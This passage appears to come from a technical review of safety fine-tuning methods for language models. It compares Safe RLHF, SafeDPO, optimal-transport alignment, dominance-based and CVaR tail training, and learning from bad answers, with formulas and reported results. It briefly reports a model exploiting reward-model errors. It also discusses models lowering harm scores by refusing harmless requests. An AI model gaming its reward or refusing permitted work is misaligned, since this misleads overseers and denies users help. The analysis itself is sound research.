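| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
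| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training aimed at the worst 10% of answers greatly improved the lower tail without reducing quality near the average. The model that scored these answers had also guided the training, but a separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, likewise rated the adjustable model about as highly as versions trained for each risk level.

The paper's movie-review results are less reliable. For the version trained on the worst 90%, the reported average is 0.29 over the worst fifth of answers and 0.89 over the worst four-fifths. For both figures to be right, the answers in between would have to average 1.09, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

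### Limits on harm

Instead of rewarding better worst cases, a developer can set a limit on harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, set out the objective, training solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

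where $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harm score, or cost, and $\tau$ is the limit. In practice, the software trains the model on $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes. If the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and if the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. Suppose 99% of answers have a cost of −1, 1% have a cost of 90, and the limit is 0. The average is −0.09, which is within the limit. If training lowered the cost of the safe answers to −2, the dangerous ones could have a cost of up to 198. This is possible because safe answers can have negative costs. If harmful answers had a cost of 1 and all others had a cost of 0, the average would be the rate of harmful answers, and making the other answers safer would not lower it.

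*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training that checks an upper confidence bound on the model's average harmfulness. This gives more certainty about the average, but a model can still pass while giving some very harmful answers. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, add a limit on harmfulness to DPO, which is more stable than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. They report higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same limit.

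SafeDPO makes a smaller change to DPO. Its data, as *Suan* (2026) explains, add a label to each answer that marks it as safe or unsafe. *BSO* (2026) describes the training in two steps. If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the software swaps them. It then runs DPO with an extra margin $\Delta$ on every pair that contains one safe and one unsafe answer. For such a pair, the loss becomes

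$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,] - \Delta\bigr)$$

where $y_w$ is now always the safe answer. In ordinary DPO, the factor that sets the strength of the push starts at 0.5. With a margin of 2 it starts at 0.88, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it doesn't fall to 0.5 until the gap reaches 20. *BSO* notes that the margin is a heuristic, not a consequence of the safety objective.

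If every pair already ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, the swap changes nothing, and SafeDPO is just DPO with a margin. Janiak and colleagues' safety pairs had this form, so the low rates of harmful answers they found after DPO are indirect evidence for the approach. But the labels don't record how bad an unsafe answer is, so SafeDPO penalizes a catastrophic answer no more than a mildly harmful one.

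### Comparing whole distributions

First-order stochastic dominance is a stricter requirement than a better average. It requires one distribution to be at least as good as another at every quantile. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the quantile functions of two sets of scores, $A$ dominates $B$ when $Q_A(u) \ge Q_B(u)$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1.

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, apply this idea to preference data. Their method, alignment via optimal transport (AOT), has a version for unpaired answers. For each batch, it calculates $h_\theta$, the change in log-probability since the reference model, for $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected answers. It sorts the two lists separately, matches the lowest chosen value with the lowest rejected one, the next with the next and so on, and minimizes

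$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})}\Bigr)$$

where $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$th lowest values for chosen and rejected answers.

AOT uses the DPO loss but pairs the answers differently. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one 3 on one prompt, and they score 4 and −2 on another. DPO compares answers within each prompt, where the gaps are −2 and 6, so it pushes hardest on the first prompt. AOT matches chosen and rejected answers by rank across prompts, pairing 1 with −2 and 4 with 3. Both gaps are positive, so there is no violation of dominance, even though the model has moved the wrong way on the first prompt.

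Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 17.1% before training, 27.4% after DPO, 29.9% after paired AOT and 31.3% after unpaired AOT. On six other benchmarks, AOT scored about the same as DPO.

AOT compares changes in the log-probability of answers already in the dataset, mixed across prompts, rather than the quality of answers that the model generates. Like DPO, it allows likelihood displacement, because the chosen answers can dominate the rejected ones even if every chosen answer loses probability. Melnyk and colleagues report no lower-tail score for new answers.

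Chittepu and colleagues do compare the costs of newly sampled answers. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with the condition

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\theta(u),\, 0\bigr)\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_\theta$ are the cost quantiles of the reference and trained models, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The weights $w(u)$ set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights cover all of it, and putting weight only on the highest costs gives a CVaR version. During training, the method samples two answers per prompt, scores them, estimates the cost quantiles, and adds a term to each answer's reward based on how that answer affects the quantiles.

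The condition counts improvements but not losses. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a model would meet it if the best half of its answers improved by 30 points each while the worst 1% became 100 points worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if such losses vanish, which they expect to happen near the end of training.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on BeaverTails. The cost model classified 55% of answers as safe after SFT, 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after the CVaR version. The SFT model had learned only general instructions, so its low score is little evidence of how well imitating safe answers would work.

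The CVaR version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its answers won fewer reward-model comparisons. RAD with exponentially increasing weights avoided most of this trade-off, with a 96% safety rate, about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF, and lower tail costs.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the models' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, but this difference is not clear given the variation between training runs. The exponential version did better, with less harmful answers in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful ones in 19.9%. RAD pools costs across prompts, so these gains could come from handling the riskiest prompts better rather than from giving fewer bad answers to each prompt.

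### Learning from the best and worst samples

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model to answer as if it had drawn $n$ samples and kept the best. They prove that this target beats the original model in $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, and that no target with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original has a win rate more than one percentage point higher. With $n = 8$, the target would win 89% of comparisons and give an answer from the original model's worst tenth only once in 100 million answers.

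SFT on the best samples would reach this target with unlimited data. Gui and colleagues add a contrastive loss on the best and worst samples, with a fixed goal for the gap between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h_\theta(y_{\text{best}}) - h_\theta(y_{\text{worst}})\bigr] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For $n = 8$ this is about 18.1, so the best sample typically has to become about 76 million times more likely relative to the worst. The contrastive push stops when it reaches this fixed goal, whereas DPO has no stopping point. The SFT term keeps the best sample's probability from falling.

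The method draws eight answers to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and trains with an SFT loss on the best answer and a contrastive loss on the best and worst. Gui and colleagues tested it on Pythia-2.8B with dialogue and summarization data. SFT on the best answers alone improved the model only marginally. With the contrastive loss alone, the model learned much faster but tended to become more likely to give very long answers. Combining the losses gave high win rates with little change in length, whereas models trained with DPO to similar win rates wrote answers nearly twice as long.

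Both losses had the same target distribution and used the same best answers, so the comparison is unusually fair. SFT's weak result must come from learning slowly, not from a different goal. However, the win rate doesn't show which tail changed.

### Separate weights for good and bad answers

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, drop the pairs and give good and bad answers separate weights. Their method, from Google DeepMind, maximizes

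$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] - (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

With $w = 1$ the first term is plain imitation of good answers, and with $w = 0$ the model learns only from bad ones. The last term keeps the model close to the reference.

The anchor is essential for learning from bad answers alone, and a simple identity explains why. Let $b(y)$ be 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. Then

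$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(1-b)\log \pi_\theta\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[b\log \pi_\theta\bigr]$$

The left side of the equation is the objective for imitating the reference model's good answers. On the right side, the first term is the anchor, apart from a constant, and the second lowers the probability of bad answers. Training against bad answers with this anchor is therefore the same as imitating the good ones. Without the anchor, the objective does not specify what the model should write instead.

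Suppose the reference model gives good answer A 60% of the time, good answer B 30% and bad answer C 10%. If each answer has its own logit, training only against C leads to these probabilities:

| Anchor weight $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 20 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

With no anchor, the squeezing effect removes B along with C, leaving only A. If A were an unlabeled failure, the model would end up always failing. The ideal anchor weight is one divided by the share of bad answers, or 10 in this example. This weight removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B. A larger weight leaves some of C in place.

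Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one fixed weight for all prompts, although the ideal weight is higher where failures are rarer. In their language experiment, they sampled four answers from Gemma 2B to each of 500,000 prompts and labeled the two lowest-reward answers as bad. With half of the answers labeled bad, the ideal weight is 2, which is the weight they used when training only on bad answers.

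The model learned from either kind of answer alone but faster from both, and its results were competitive with DPO. Later in training, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers less often because the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The version that used both kinds of answer reached this point soonest.

An experiment with a block-stacking robot shows how much bad examples can help when good ones are scarce. Imitating all the recorded attempts gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the good ones gave 27. Imitating all of them while also training the model to make the bad attempts less likely gave 77, and weighting the good ones more heavily raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make the effect strong, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

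### Choosing SFT, DPO or both

If the tail claim were correct, users who can generate many answers and keep the best one would want SFT on strong examples, and operators of unattended services would want DPO. A developer who needs both excellent best answers and few failures would run SFT first and then DPO.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO for training a small add-on that makes an existing model safer. SFT on a safer model's answers kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse. SFT followed by DPO gave fluent and safe answers. The order the tail claim recommends therefore worked, but DPO alone didn't simply improve the lower tail, because it replaced unsafe answers with poorly written ones.

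SFT doesn't fix failures on prompts its examples don't cover, as Chaudhary and colleagues showed with hostile prompts. DPO doesn't train against failures that never appear as rejected answers, and can make them more common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find that safety training overfits severely, in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They attribute the overfitting to the model learning one answer in a pair better than the other, and compensate by adjusting how strongly training acts on each answer.

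Using both methods doesn't close these gaps if they use the same prompts. Rare failures also seldom get into the data. With 60,000 prompts and two sampled answers to each, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about 12 times. A one-in-a-million failure would probably not appear, so neither loss could act on it directly.

### What tail training costs

CVaR training has the same shortage of examples. If $\alpha$ is 1% and training samples eight answers per prompt, 92% of prompts will produce no answer from the worst 1%. Each tail answer that does appear gets a weight of 100, so the updates vary greatly from batch to batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* trained with $\alpha$ no lower than 0.1, far above the failure rates that matter in a large deployment. Its results show that ordinary bad answers improved, but they don't show that catastrophic ones became rarer.

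One way to reduce bad answers is to generate them deliberately during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a method that samples low-reward answers more often than the model would normally write them, so rare failures contribute more updates. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a DPO variant that uses special toxic tokens to generate harmful answers, then trains the model to make them less likely. Both methods depend on the generated failures resembling those that occur in real use.

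Judge errors also do more damage in the tail. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge gives equally low scores to 2% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the answers that training makes less likely would then be harmless. A harmful answer that the judge scores highly never enters the tail, so CVaR training ignores it. Methods that use both the highest and lowest scores, such as BoNBoN, are vulnerable to judge errors at both ends.

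A model can also improve its worst harm score by refusing more requests. If the score counts only harm, a model that refuses every request has a perfect lower tail. The harmlessness scores in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* don't measure helpfulness, so some of the gain may have come from evasive answers. The paper warns that too much caution can make a model less helpful in casual conversation or creative writing, and recommends a larger $\alpha$ for those uses.

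Developers can reduce this problem by scoring a needless refusal as a bad answer. A model that refused everything would then have a poor lower tail on harmless prompts. The penalty for a needless refusal has to be smaller than the penalty for serious harm, or training could favor a dangerous answer over a needless refusal.
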